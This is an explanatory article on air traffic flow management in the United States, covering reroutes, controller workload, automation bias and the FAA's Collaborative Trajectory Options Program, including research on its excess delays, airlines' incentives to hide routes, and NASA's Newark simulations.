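# Automated rerouting in air traffic flow management: decision support, workload and safety

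## How air traffic flow is managed and who decides a reroute

Air traffic flow management balances planned traffic against the capacity of airports and airspace, from months ahead until minutes before a flight reaches a crowded area. It mostly involves holding some flights on the ground or rerouting them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is in charge of it. FAA staff now do much of the work with software that predicts congestion, gathers the routes airlines would accept, and recommends or assigns reroutes. The agency began using an AI-supported planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) in September 2026 and extended it to the whole country in November.

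Managing traffic flow and keeping aircraft safely apart are separate jobs done by different people. Pilots know the controllers who keep aircraft apart because they talk to them by radio. AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide by the American pilots' association, describes flow management as the side of air traffic control that is "largely invisible to many pilots".

### Sectors, centers and the Command Center

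A controller manages the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, and talks to their pilots. A busy sector may need a small team. Tower controllers handle the few miles around an airport, and approach controllers handle the wider area where flights climb out or line up to land. Between airports, flights pass through the airspace of the 22 en route centers, 20 of them in the contiguous United States. Each center divides its airspace into many sectors, and a long flight passes from one controller to the next as it crosses sector boundaries.

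Traffic managers plan the flows of aircraft that controllers then handle. Every en route center has a traffic management unit, and so do some of the larger terminal facilities. Most traffic managers trained as controllers, but they do not talk to pilots as traffic managers. The local units answer to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. Tarrance Kramer, a working controller, compared the Command Center in AVweb's *The Invisible Hand* (2013) to a conductor who plays no instrument. It has no radio frequencies or sectors, and its staff oversee the whole national system, about five thousand aircraft at any moment.

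Authority depends mainly on whose airspace a decision affects. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, the Command Center has the final say on any measure that affects more than one facility, while a local unit may space out traffic between its own sectors or shift arrivals from one entry point to another. The FAA's *Section 7. Traffic Management Initiatives* lets two neighboring facilities agree on spacing of up to ten miles without Command Center approval, but they must involve the Command Center in anything likely to delay flights by 15 minutes or more. Traffic managers must also use the least restrictive method that works.

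Controllers must carry out these measures, but under the FAA's *Section 1. General*, the measures do not take priority over separating aircraft or keeping the sector orderly. If delivering the spacing a traffic manager requested would bring two aircraft too close together, the controller keeps them apart and tells the supervisor.

### The ordinary tools

The mildest tool is "miles-in-trail" spacing, which sets a minimum distance between successive aircraft on the same path. Traffic managers in the centers convert between distance and time at seven miles a minute, so flights three minutes apart count as 21 miles apart.

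When an airport cannot take all the flights due to land, the Command Center can run a ground delay program. Traffic managers set an hourly arrival rate. Software gives each inbound flight an arrival slot and then, according to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, subtracts the expected flying time to get a departure time. The aircraft waits at the gate instead of circling near its destination. A ground stop is a blunter measure that keeps flights bound for the affected airport or airspace on the ground until whoever ordered it lifts it, and it overrides every other measure.

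To manage a problem in the airspace between airports, a traffic manager draws a line or a box on the screen, adds altitudes and times, and gets a list of every flight due to cross it. The FAA's *Section 8. Flow Evaluation Area (FEA), Flow Constrained Area (FCA)* calls this a flow evaluation area while staff are studying a possible problem, and a flow constrained area when the flights on the list are subject to a limit. An airspace flow program assigns a departure time to every flight due to cross such an area, whatever its destination. AOPA advises pilots that they can sometimes fly around the area and can usually fly under it, though flying under it means staying low.

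A route is a string of named points and airways in a flight plan, such as "JERES J211 LEONI WEVEL ROC", which AOPA gives as a required route from Washington Dulles to Rochester. Most formal reroutes come from the National Playbook, a public collection of routes that facilities have agreed on in advance so that traffic managers can put one into effect with little negotiation.

### A storm over one sector

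Traffic managers use a number, which the FAA calls the Monitor Alert Parameter, to judge when a sector is getting too full. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) described how the FAA's flow management software predicted a sector's traffic minute by minute and raised an alert for any 15-minute interval in which demand exceeded that number. The alert prompts managers to look at the problem, but the number is not a hard limit. Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, local staff may lower it for thunderstorms, turbulence or broken equipment. The FAA recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead.

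In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a sector has an alert value of 18 aircraft, treated here as its capacity. If flights spend an average of 12 minutes in the sector, it can handle 90 an hour. Traffic managers expect 60 evenly spaced flights an hour this afternoon, so about 12 aircraft will be inside at any moment and nobody needs to act. Then forecasters predict thunderstorms over part of the sector from four to six o'clock, and the traffic management unit halves the alert value to nine, which reduces capacity to 45 flights an hour. Demand will exceed capacity by 15 flights an hour, or 30 flights over the two hours.

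Suppose the traffic managers handle this only by delaying flights, with an airspace flow program set at 45 flights an hour. Flights are due every 60 seconds but slots come every 80, so each flight waits 20 seconds longer than the one before it. The flight with the last slot before six o'clock waits 30 minutes. At six the storm clears with 30 flights still in the queue. The sector can then take 30 more flights an hour than are due, so the queue lasts until seven. The waiting adds up to 2,700 minutes, an average of 15 minutes for each of 180 flights.

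Rerouting seems to add far less time than delaying flights, but the sector next to the storm limits how many can go around. If the route around the storm's southern edge adds ten minutes, 30 reroutes would add 300 minutes of flying. Suppose the sector to the south can handle 15 aircraft at once and already expects 13. Fifteen extra flights an hour, each staying 12 minutes, would put three more aircraft inside at any time, one too many. Ten an hour would just fit, so the traffic managers reroute ten an hour and delay the rest. The longest wait falls to 12 minutes and the total wait to 700, while the 20 rerouted flights spend 200 extra minutes in the air. Together that is 900 minutes, compared with 2,700 from delays alone, although a minute in the air burns more fuel than a minute at the gate.

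Traffic managers have an automated tool for this calculation. Angle of Attack's *Reroute Impact Assessment (RRIA)* includes an FAA glossary entry on a function that estimates the sector loads and delays a proposed reroute would cause, including any "spill over" into neighboring airspace. The estimate still depends on the forecast, so the reroute could send 20 flights into the storm if it drifts south, or make airlines pay for an unnecessary detour if it never forms. The estimate also doesn't show which 20 flights should go around, which the airlines are better placed to judge than the FAA.

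### From proposal to cockpit

The reroute in the example starts with a traffic manager at the center responsible for the stormy sector. The manager draws a flow evaluation area, shares it with the Command Center and proposes the reroute. Because the new path crosses into other centers, the Command Center decides whether to approve it, after its staff confer with the facilities that would receive the traffic. They then publish an advisory that gives the reason, the flights covered, the hours and the route. Under the FAA's *Section 20. Route Advisories*, every advisory carries a label. "Required" means that airlines and facilities must act on the advisory, and "recommended" means that they should consider it. Other labels mark advisories about measures the FAA is only planning and advisories that are purely informational.

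Airlines can choose a reroute before the FAA assigns one. The airline's dispatcher, who plans the flight and shares responsibility for it with the captain, makes this choice. When the Command Center invites preferences, the dispatcher can submit a route that avoids the constrained area or file a new flight plan. Facilities then assign a default route to any flights still on the list of affected flights. If enough airlines avoid the area voluntarily, the Command Center may not need to require reroutes.

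Who changes the flight plan depends on how close the flight is to departure. Until 45 minutes before departure, the dispatcher should amend it. After that, the FAA takes over, and the center responsible for the departure must make sure the flight is on the right route. A function called pre-departure reroute lets a traffic manager there amend the plan quickly, which is useful when routes out of a city keep opening and closing because of storms. The tower controller then gives the pilot the revised clearance.

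Software can introduce errors at that last handover without anyone noticing. In February 2018 a traffic manager at the Washington center used pre-departure reroute on a flight whose original plan contained a coded departure route, a shorthand code for a complete route. Hogan (2018), in *TMU Pre-departure Reroute (PDRR) Disabled*, an alert to FAA managers and technicians, reported that the tower's printed strip showed the new route but kept the old code. The traffic manager's decision was sound and the software had recorded it, but a tower controller could have read the old code to the pilot, who would then have set off on a different route from the one in the FAA's computers. The FAA rated the problem critical and disabled the function at every en route center. Nothing in the alert suggests that a pilot flew the wrong route.

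Once the aircraft is flying, the center tracking and talking to it takes over. A traffic manager there can use a function called airborne reroute to build a new route for each flight and send the routes electronically to ERAM, the center's main computer system. Each new route appears on the screen of the sector's controller, who issues it to the pilot. A controller may also turn an aircraft off its planned path at any time to keep it clear of another.

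Operators have a right to refuse a specific route, but refusing does not get them the route they wanted. The FAA lists the alternatives as waiting on the ground, diverting to another airport, or asking to stay on the filed route. An airline that wants an exemption asks the Tactical Customer Advocate, a specialist at the Command Center, who coordinates with the facilities and gives an answer. According to NBAA, the business aviation association, a pilot who cannot accept a reroute because of fuel or safety must tell the controller, who then works with the pilot to find another. If the Command Center cancels a reroute, flights already on it normally stay on it.

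### What makes a sector hard to work

The number of aircraft is a poor guide to a controller's workload. Fifteen aircraft in level flight along parallel airways may need little more than an initial radio call and a handoff. Fewer aircraft can take far more effort if some are climbing through the altitudes of others or if two streams cross, because the controller has to predict each conflict and act on it. The controller also has to coordinate with a neighboring controller whenever a flight enters or leaves the sector. Radio calls add to the workload because only one person can speak on a frequency at a time, and in bad weather many pilots ask to fly around clouds.

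The FAA's alert values show how long the count remained the dominant measure. Starting in 1995, the agency calculated them from the average time flights spent in a sector. In its *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), the FAA acknowledged that this method ignored each sector's particular workload and complexity. The method also left out the combined sectors that facilities often run. The FAA replaced it with a workload model developed with the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization.

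Researchers can't measure workload directly, so they ask controllers to rate it, either on a short scale every few minutes during a simulation or afterwards on a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. They also count radio calls, handoffs, keystrokes and clearances. The two kinds of measure can disagree. For example, a controller who is silently working out how to get a climbing aircraft through a stream of others may rate the workload as high while doing very little that researchers can count.

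A flow decision made hours earlier changes all of this for people who had no part in it, and it can move work from one facility to another. Kramer's example is a low overcast at Chicago O'Hare, with inbound flights five or ten miles apart and approach controllers already stretched. If the Command Center has the en route center deliver those flights 30 miles apart, the approach controllers' workload eases, but the center's controllers work harder to create the gaps. Reroutes have a similar effect. In the storm example, the southern sector ends up with 15 aircraft, which is its limit, but some of them may now cut across its usual flow, and those 15 could be harder to handle than 16 that follow it. Timing also matters. If a dispatcher amends a route an hour before departure, the sector controllers spend no radio time on it. The same change in flight takes a call, a readback from the pilot and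 often a question or two, when the frequency is already busy because of the storm.

The FAA has fewer controllers for this work than it wants. According to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, it had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026 against a target of 12,563, with about 4,000 more people in training. The en route centers, where most rerouted traffic goes, had 4,362 certified controllers in September 2025 against a target of 5,068, a shortfall of 14 percent. The FAA lowered its target this year by changing its estimate of how much of their time controllers are available for duty. The controllers' union objects to the new model and says it had no input, as FLYING reported in May 2026. The overtime rate rose from 1.7 percent in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2025. More than 41 percent of certified controllers work six ten-hour days a week, according to a union figure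 cited in a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2026). The FAA hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, according to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026), but new hires need two to three years to progress through training, and many never finish.

When a facility is short of staff, the FAA can use overtime or reduce traffic. Traffic managers reduce it with the same delays and reroutes they use for a thunderstorm.

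### How far the software goes

Software that helps with these decisions can also change how people make them. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. Researchers have looked for it in simulator experiments with controllers. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Loss of situation awareness is no longer knowing accurately where the aircraft are and what they will do next, which makes it harder for a person to take over when the software fails.

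The risks depend on what the software does. Some software only shows information, such as a sector alert or a list of flights crossing a line, and the traffic manager decides what to do. The main danger then is that the prediction is wrong or that nobody looks at it. Other software recommends an action by ranking possible routes or naming a flight that would gain from a different one, and a person accepts or rejects the advice. Automation bias then becomes a direct concern, especially when the person has only a few minutes to deal with 30 flights.

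Software can also act, and has long assigned departure times to individual flights once a traffic manager has set the hourly rate. FAA procedures cover conflicts between automated systems. ERAM can alter routes automatically to fit local rules, so when a traffic manager reroutes a flight, the flow management system can mark part of the new route as protected, which stops ERAM from changing it back. The Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP) assigns each flight both a delay and a route chosen from options that its airline has ranked in advance. Kulkarni (2018) studied CTOP at NASA in *Model of Collaborative Trajectory Options Program Performance*.

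## The Collaborative Trajectory Options Program

Before CTOP, the FAA used required reroutes to send flights around crowded airspace and airspace flow programs to delay them. Novak (2010), in *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program*, an FAA briefing for airlines and software suppliers, described CTOP as a way to do both at once. The FAA would set the number of flights each area could take, airlines would list the routes they were willing to fly, and software would give each flight the best route still available. The FAA also wanted to get rid of paper and phone calls. Ground delay programs already ran on electronic messages between the FAA's computers and the airlines', but reroutes did not.

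CTOP can also manage several areas in one program, such as the stormy sector in the earlier example and the sector to its south. The FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014), an advisory circular for pilots and airlines, describes a similar case in which a north–south line of thunderstorms might need one flow constrained area over the storms and another at each end to limit the traffic going around them. Traffic managers could also put an area at each of the four arrival gates of a large airport, or at New York's western departure gates.

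### How the software picks a route

A traffic manager at the Command Center draws the areas and sets a rate for each one in every 15-minute period. The rate can be the number of flights entering the area or the number inside it at once. The software then lists every flight with a possible route through one of the areas. Exempt flights, such as those already in the air, keep their preferred route.

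The software orders the remaining flights by the time each was originally due to reach a constrained area. Starting with the earliest, it gives each flight the lowest-cost option still available. Operations researchers Estes and Ball (2019) describe this procedure in *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, a critique of the program's design.

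An airline sends its options in a trajectory option set. Each line gives a route, an altitude and a speed. The airline can add a relative trajectory cost, the earliest and latest takeoff times at which it would accept the option, and the minimum notice it needs. The relative cost is measured in minutes of ground delay. In Estes and Ball's example, a detour adds ten minutes of flying and the airline considers a minute in the air twice as expensive as a minute on the ground, so the detour's relative cost is 20. The airline would rather wait for the direct route unless the wait is longer than 20 minutes.

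The FAA's circular includes a sample set of seven options for a flight from Denver to Washington Dulles, with costs from 0 to 120 minutes. The 65-minute option is valid only for takeoffs between 20:30 and 22:00, and the two highest-cost options need 45 minutes' notice, which an airline might use to load more fuel, for example. In one of the briefing's examples, it is 14:05, a flight is due to leave at 14:40, and one of its routes needs an hour's notice. The flight can't leave on that route before 15:05, so the software adds 25 minutes of delay to that option even though the route avoids the constrained area. An airline can also list the same route twice, with a cost of 15 minutes for takeoffs before 15:30 and 25 minutes for later ones.

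For each option, the software finds the first free slot at the first constrained area on the route and works out how long the flight would have to wait on the ground to meet it. It then calculates

total cost = relative trajectory cost + ground delay

and assigns the option with the lowest total. Options that would push any area over its rate are out.

Suppose a flight is ready to take off at 15:00 and its airline has listed three routes. The direct route crosses the storm area and has a relative cost of 0. The southern route crosses a second constrained area and has a relative cost of 15. The northern route avoids both areas and has a relative cost of 40. Earlier flights have taken most of the slots in the storm area, so the direct route would mean a 35-minute wait. The southern area accepts six flights every 15 minutes, or one every two and a half minutes. This flight would reach it at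 16:10, but four flights ahead of it hold the first four slots from then on, so it would wait ten minutes for the next slot, at 16:20. Adding each route's wait to its relative cost gives 35 for the direct route, 25 for the southern and 40 for the northern, so the software assigns the southern route and a takeoff time of 15:10.

Then the weather spreads south, and the traffic manager cuts the southern rate to two flights every 15 minutes. If the same four flights are still ahead, their slots are now seven and a half minutes apart, and the next free slot is at 16:40.

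| Route | Relative cost | Delay before the cut | Total before | Delay after the cut | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the storm area | 0 | 35 | 35 (assigned after the cut) | 35 | 35 |
| Southern | 15 | 10 | 25 (assigned before the cut) | 30 | 45 |
| Northern | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The flight now waits 35 minutes and goes through the storm area, although the rate there has not changed. It takes a slot that would have gone to a later flight, which might now be better off taking its own detour than waiting. Changing the rate in one area can therefore lengthen the queue in another.

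A flight without an option set still goes into the program. The software uses its flight plan or, if the airline hasn't filed one, the route the airline said it intended to use or the one the flight has taken in the past. With only one route available, the software can only delay the flight, by 35 minutes in this example, though the airline can still file a new route by hand. If an airline lists several routes but leaves out their costs, the software picks the one with the shortest delay. In this example, it would pick the northern route, which the airline considers as bad as a 40-minute wait, to avoid a ten-minute wait on the southern one.

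After the FAA issues the program, airlines can still send a new option set, which the software processes immediately, or swap slots between their own flights. Under the design in Novak's briefing, a flight's route locks 45 minutes before departure.

### New work for traffic managers and dispatchers

Under CTOP, traffic managers don't have to choose which flights to reroute, such as the 20 in the storm example, because the figures in the airlines' option sets determine this. They also don't have to design a separate plan for ending the program. As the weather improves, they raise the rates, and the software gives flights shorter delays and better routes.

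In exchange, traffic managers have to describe the problem in much more detail. A four-hour program with three areas needs 48 rates, one for each area in each 15-minute period. *Demonstrating Early-Adopter Benefits of Submitting Multiple Trajectory Options for Airlines* (Hodell, Brasil and colleagues, 2020) reported that a traffic planner had to set the capacities of several areas manually, one at a time. Choosing the rates is also harder than in an airspace flow program. *Stochastic and Simulation-based Models for Setting Flow Rates in Collaborative Trajectory Options* (2019) pointed out that demand in each area is uncertain because a flight may have more than one route. The traffic manager has to set the rates, run the model, check where the flights went, and try again if an area looks wrong.

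Besides the conferring and route checks that other reroutes need, the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) requires the Command Center to make sure that the program is controlling demand once it is running, and to revise it as necessary. The en route centers monitor its effects and ask for adjustments, and towers report flights that can't meet their departure times.

Traffic managers may also have to explain the results. The software sends the airline the total cost it calculated for each option, so a dispatcher can see why a flight got the southern route. The dispatcher can't tell from those figures why the southern rate was six rather than eight, because the rate is a judgment about the weather and the sector's controllers. An airline unhappy with an assignment would have to raise it with the people who set the rate.

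Other programs can also interfere with CTOP. A flight in a ground delay program keeps its assigned departure time, and CTOP gives it its lowest-cost route, so CTOP can't delay that flight to smooth the flow through a crowded area. According to an FAA reference on how traffic measures interact, tools developed separately sometimes produced undesirable results together. The FAA was managing the problem through procedures and training.

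CTOP has an optional function that does some of the monitoring. The traffic manager sets an upper and a lower trigger for each period, and the software compares predicted demand with the rate about every ten minutes. If the gap exceeds a trigger, the software recalculates the program and sends out new routes and delays without anyone approving them. According to Novak's briefing, this would keep demand near capacity "without imposing undue workload on the traffic manager". The function saves the traffic manager from revising the program by hand, but someone still has to choose the triggers and decide whether the forecast is stable enough to let the software change flights' routes unsupervised. In the four-hour program, the triggers would bring the number of settings to 144, although many could be the same.

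Little evidence supports the claim about workload. Hodell and colleagues ran CTOP simulations with airline and FAA staff and recorded delays, reroutes, extra flying time and the participants' opinions, but they didn't collect workload ratings. Estes and Ball didn't measure workload either, but they knew the program well and, contrary to the FAA, judged that its flexibility and complexity led to significant overhead, with a "substantial burden both on the FAA and airlines".

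The burden on airlines was clear from the beginning. Many dispatchers had flight planning systems that calculated one route at a time, so they would have had to build and compare each option themselves. Those systems also lacked much of the information needed to compare routes, including connecting passengers, crew hours and airport curfews. Dispatchers knew this information from experience or looked it up, but the program required someone to convert it into a number of minutes for every route of every flight.

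Business aviation had a more basic problem. At the same event, NBAA presented a survey of more than 400 operators. Over 90 percent had no dispatchers, so their pilots planned the flights, and over 60 percent didn't know about reroutes or constraints before filing. The FAA had no plans to build an interface for them. NBAA expected most airlines to use CTOP and warned that operators who couldn't would be at a disadvantage.

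### Too much delay with the right settings

Estes and Ball found that CTOP can produce far more delay than necessary even if traffic managers set every rate correctly. This happens because the software handles flights one at a time. According to Novak's briefing, each assignment takes account of earlier flights "but with no thought of the flights that follow it".

Ball (2018) gave a simple example in *Decision Support Capabilities for Effective Application of Collaborative Trajectory Options Programs (CTOP)*. One flight a minute is due at an area that can accept only one every two minutes. Every flight has an alternative route that the software treats as equivalent to a ten-minute delay. The first flight has no delay, and each one after it waits a minute longer than the one before, up to ten minutes for the 11th. The 12th would wait 11 minutes, so the software reroutes it. The 13th takes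 the next slot after a ten-minute wait, the 14th is rerouted, and the pattern continues. From the 11th flight on, every flight has either a ten-minute delay or the equivalent reroute.

CTOP reroutes seven of the 25 flights, which adds 70 minutes, and the other 18 spend a combined 125 minutes waiting on the ground, for a total of 195 minutes. If the software had rerouted every other flight from the start, 12 reroutes would have added ten minutes each and the other 13 flights would have flown their original routes without waiting, for a total of 120 minutes. The five extra reroutes would have added 50 minutes but removed all 125 minutes of waiting.

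Estes and Ball worked this out in general. Let *R* be the number of flights due per minute, *a* the fraction of them that the area can accept, and *g* the relative cost of going around. If no flights go around, the delay of the *k*th flight is

*d*(*k*) = *k*/(*aR*) − *k*/*R* = (1 − *a*)*k*/(*aR*)

The delay grows steadily until it reaches *g* at flight number *gRa*/(1 − *a*). After that, every flight incurs a penalty of *g*. If the software rerouted just enough flights from the start, only the rerouted share, 1 − *a*, would incur *g*, and the average penalty would be (1 − *a*)*g*.

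The waste is therefore proportionally worst when the loss of capacity is small. If the area can still take 90 percent of the flights, rerouting one flight in ten would be enough to prevent a queue. CTOP instead lets the queue build until all ten flights lose as much time as a detour would add. The queue does build more slowly when the loss is small. With capacity at 90 percent, one flight due each minute and a ten-minute detour, the delay takes 90 flights to reach ten minutes.

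Estes and Ball acknowledged that rerouting early is risky. Their calculation assumes a long period of reduced capacity, whereas CTOP handles changes in capacity well. If the storm clears after 20 minutes, flights waiting at the gate can leave, but those that left early on a detour will have burned extra fuel unnecessarily. Some flights would also have to take a detour when waiting would have been cheaper, and their airlines would want to know what they would get in return.

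### Why an airline might hide a route

Estes and Ball showed that submitting a trajectory option set (TOS) can put an airline at a disadvantage, although the FAA's circular assured airlines that "There is never a disadvantage to submitting a TOS". An airline that lists a route around the area can lose a slot that it could have used for another flight.

In this illustrative example, an airline has two flights. Flight A is due at the area at 16:00, but the first free slot is at 16:30. Its route around the area has a relative cost of 20, which is less than the 30-minute wait. Flight B is due at 16:10 and has no route around the area. Slots are two minutes apart, and six flights from other airlines are in line between A and B.

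If the airline lists A's other route, the software reroutes A and every flight behind it moves up one slot. B gets the 16:42 slot and waits 32 minutes. The airline's total, including A's detour, is 52 minutes. If the airline doesn't list the route, A gets the 16:30 slot. The airline then gives that slot to B, which waits 20 minutes, and files the detour for A itself. The total is 40 minutes. A flies the detour in both cases, but the airline saves 12 minutes by not listing it.

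Those 12 minutes come from the six flights in between, each of which would have moved up two minutes. According to Hodell and colleagues, airline representatives had noticed this danger and asked NASA whether the only airline offering options would have to give up its slots to competitors.

Airlines also have reasons to misstate the costs. Ball's project found that in past airspace flow programs, airlines accepted much more ground delay before rerouting than the researchers had expected. On average, flights that stayed in the program were initially assigned 65 minutes of delay and ended up with 33, while flights that went around were assigned 17 and ended up with 25. Ball thought airlines might be gambling that other flights would leave the program and shorten their delays. He described the data as an imperfect sample, but if he is right, a single number for the cost of a detour doesn't capture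 an airline's preference for waiting to see if its delay shrinks.

### The proposed repairs

To remove the reason for hiding routes, Estes and Ball borrowed a procedure called compression from ground delay programs. In those programs, when an airline cancels a flight, compression offers the empty slot to that airline's other flights first. The FAA uses it so that airlines have no reason to hide cancellations. In CTOP, flight B would get flight A's slot as soon as the software rerouted A, so the airline would get the same 12 minutes whether it listed or hid the route.

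Estes and Ball proposed to reduce the excess delay by counting the benefit to later flights. Before deciding whether to reroute a flight, the software would add up the costs of all the airline's flights with and without the reroute, and choose the option with the lower total. It would count only savings to the same airline, so no airline would have to take a detour for a competitor's benefit. This simple version can overestimate the savings, because some of the later flights may be rerouted anyway. Estes and Ball therefore also tested a version that calculates the airline's best use of its slots each time.

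The researchers ran the methods on real traffic from September 6, 2016, when an airspace flow program was limiting flights from the west through the Indianapolis and Cleveland centers toward the Northeast. The airlines' costs weren't available, so the researchers drew them at random from between 0 and 90 minutes, with 18 minutes the most likely value, and repeated this 100 times. They calculated the cost of the software's plan, and then the cost after airlines had swapped slots and rerouted flights in their own interest. In a separate set of runs, airlines hid routes whenever doing so would help them. The figures are average costs per flight, in minutes of equivalent ground delay.

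| Method | Plan, all routes listed | After airlines adjust | Plan, some routes hidden | After airlines adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTOP | 27.4 | 23.4 | 44.1 | 22.5 |
| CTOP with compression | 25.8 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| Compression, counting later flights (simple version) | 21.0 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| Compression, counting later flights (best use of slots) | 21.0 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 19.7 |

Counting later flights cut the cost of the plan by 23 percent when every route was listed. After the airlines made their changes, the saving was 13 to 17 percent. The simple version did almost as well as the more elaborate one and would be easier to explain.

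Hiding routes raised the cost of CTOP's plan from 27.4 minutes to 44.1, but the final cost fell slightly. This fits the two-flight example, in which the airline's gain was other airlines' loss. When airlines hid routes, the program started with an average ground delay of 26 minutes, which the airlines then cut to six by making their own changes. A traffic manager who used the plan to predict where flights would go would be wrong about many of them. With the repairs, the plan was much closer to the outcome.

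The same experiment suggests why airlines might not have hurried to adopt CTOP. Estes and Ball calculated what would happen if the FAA gave every flight a delay on its original route and left the rest to the airlines, much as an airspace flow program does. The initial plan came to 186 minutes per flight, but the figure fell to 25.1 once the airlines had rerouted and swapped flights, compared with 23.4 for CTOP. A saving of 1.7 minutes per flight is modest given that CTOP requires new planning software and gives dispatchers new duties. The calculation probably overstates how well the older method performs, since it assumes that every airline finds its best response, which a dispatcher handling 40 flights in a storm won't do.

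The gains apply to a narrow case, with one constrained area that every flight could get around and the same cost for each extra minute of delay. Estes and Ball said that programs with several constrained areas, which are much of the reason for having CTOP, would need further work. Mohanavelu Umamagesh's University of Maryland master's thesis, *Mechanisms for Trajectory Options Allocation in Collaborative Air Traffic Flow Management* (2018), proposed four other ways to keep the queue short, using airlines' own rankings of which flights matter most.

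### A program the FAA rarely uses

The FAA put CTOP into service on March 22, 2014. Four years later, Ball wrote that "Regular and widespread use has been slow" and called the program difficult to understand and use. By then NASA was funding his project, partly to find situations where CTOP would help. The researchers listed 12, from departures out of New York to flights entering oceanic airspace. They were also trying to help traffic managers decide when to start or revise a program, by estimating how much airborne delay would result from waiting longer.

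Estes and Ball wrote in 2019 that CTOP had "not lived up to its potential" and had seen limited use. They gave no count of programs, and their source was a personal communication from Robert Hoffman, who led the NASA-funded project. Hodell and colleagues at NASA also wrote in 2020 that CTOP wasn't widely used. These researchers worked closely with the FAA and the airlines, and they agree, so they are probably right that use has been limited. The number of times the FAA has run CTOP is much less clear.

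Researchers have given several explanations for why CTOP was seldom used. Estes and Ball mentioned the overhead and the lack of a clear benefit in particular situations. Mohanavelu Umamagesh blamed concerns about how the software allocates slots and treats airlines' flights. Hodell and colleagues described a problem of timing, as most airlines had no procedure for producing several routes per flight and little reason to develop one while the FAA seldom ran the program. The FAA, in turn, had little reason to run it, because if few airlines send option sets, CTOP can only delay most flights, which an airspace flow program does with less setup. NASA ran simulations partly to show airlines that they could benefit from taking part before others did.

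CTOP was still officially available in late 2025 and early 2026. The FAA listed its 2014 CTOP circular as active in October 2025, and its *Introduction to Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* still referred readers to training modules in November. In January 2026, the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal* still had a section on the program. The FAA's *Section 6. Trajectory‐Based Operations (TBO)* listed it among the tools that facilities can use to manage traffic by time. These documents show that traffic managers may use CTOP, but not how often they do.

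Researchers have continued to use CTOP as a test case. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025) proposed a version in which each en route center would suggest the routes it preferred and negotiate with the others, instead of one program deciding for all of them. According to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, a new system will replace the aging Traffic Flow Management System, which runs CTOP. Outside CTOP, a NASA service in Texas uses option sets to look for better routes for single departures.

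## NASA's simulations of airlines offering several routes

From 2016 to 2020, NASA tested what CTOP could do if airlines took part in it. The tests were part of the Integrated Demand Management project at its Ames Research Center in California. NASA wanted to use CTOP to thin out the traffic heading for a busy airport several hours ahead. Time-based metering, a system already in service, would then space the arrivals over roughly the last 400 miles. The researchers started with Newark, which had some of the longest arrival delays in the country.

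### Two schedules for one flight

Metering software gives each arriving aircraft a time to cross a point near the airport, and controllers use speed changes and turns to get it there on time. At Newark, the software plans arrivals about 75 to 90 minutes before landing. Flights that take off inside its range, such as those from Boston or Washington Dulles, need a gap in the stream of aircraft already overhead. The tower has to call the en route center for a release time before they can leave.

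CTOP schedules flights hours ahead using predicted flying times. The metering software then makes a new schedule from the aircraft that actually turn up, so a short flight can be delayed twice. For example, CTOP might hold a Boston flight for 25 minutes to fit a slot at Newark. If traffic from the west is then heavier than planned, metering may hold the flight for another 40 minutes.

Double delays were already happening before CTOP existed. NASA's *Integrated Demand Management* (2020), an annotated list of the project's studies, describes an analysis of Newark arrivals in the summer of 2010. These delays arose partly because some flights left before their assigned times or took less time en route than planned, and partly because the two scheduling systems used different arrival rates.

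If CTOP and metering use different rates, either aircraft queue in the air or the runway handles fewer landings than it could. If CTOP sends 48 flights an hour and metering is set for 44, 12 aircraft are waiting after three hours, and the last must lose about 16 minutes in the air. In NASA's simulations, metering could absorb two minutes of delay close to the airport and three to six minutes farther out. If CTOP sends only 40 flights an hour, no queue forms, but the runway loses four landings an hour. *Evaluation of Integrated Demand Management looking into Strategic & Tactical Flow Management* (Moehlenbrink, Parke and colleagues, 2017) says traffic managers would need a good prediction of the metering rate perhaps three to six hours ahead. The researchers started with clear weather because storms make the rate much harder to predict.

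### Newark in clear weather

A pilot experiment in January 2016 was inconclusive, partly because the runs were short and the winds were mild. The researchers ran a better version in August. *Integrated Demand Management*, by Yoo, Brasil and colleagues, lists the participants as three retired traffic managers, three retired controllers and two people playing pilots. The traffic managers and controllers followed set procedures, so the experiment tested the two systems more than the participants' judgment.

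The simulation sent 196 flights to a single runway that could take 44 an hour, while demand averaged 51 to 53. In the first condition, which resembled normal practice, a controller spaced the incoming streams 30 miles apart and short flights waited for a gap. The second kept the 30-mile spacing but changed a metering setting so that the software made gaps for short flights by delaying aircraft in the air. The third used the same setting but replaced the spacing with CTOP. These are the results for one of the two traffic samples, with delays in minutes:

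| | Spacing, short flights wait | Spacing, software makes gaps | CTOP, software makes gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-minute ground delay, departures nearest Newark (median) | 48.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Total ground delay, same flights (median) | 48.5 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Ground delay, long-distance flights (median) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Airborne metering delays rated unacceptable | 14% | 31% | 6% |
| Landings per hour | 44.25 | 45.75 | 44 |

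Total delay under CTOP was about the same as under normal practice, but airborne delay fell by at least half and ground delay rose. Long-distance flights that would have left on time waited half an hour so that the flights nearest Newark could wait less. Airlines also knew about the delays much earlier, and the longest last-minute hold fell from 81 minutes to five.

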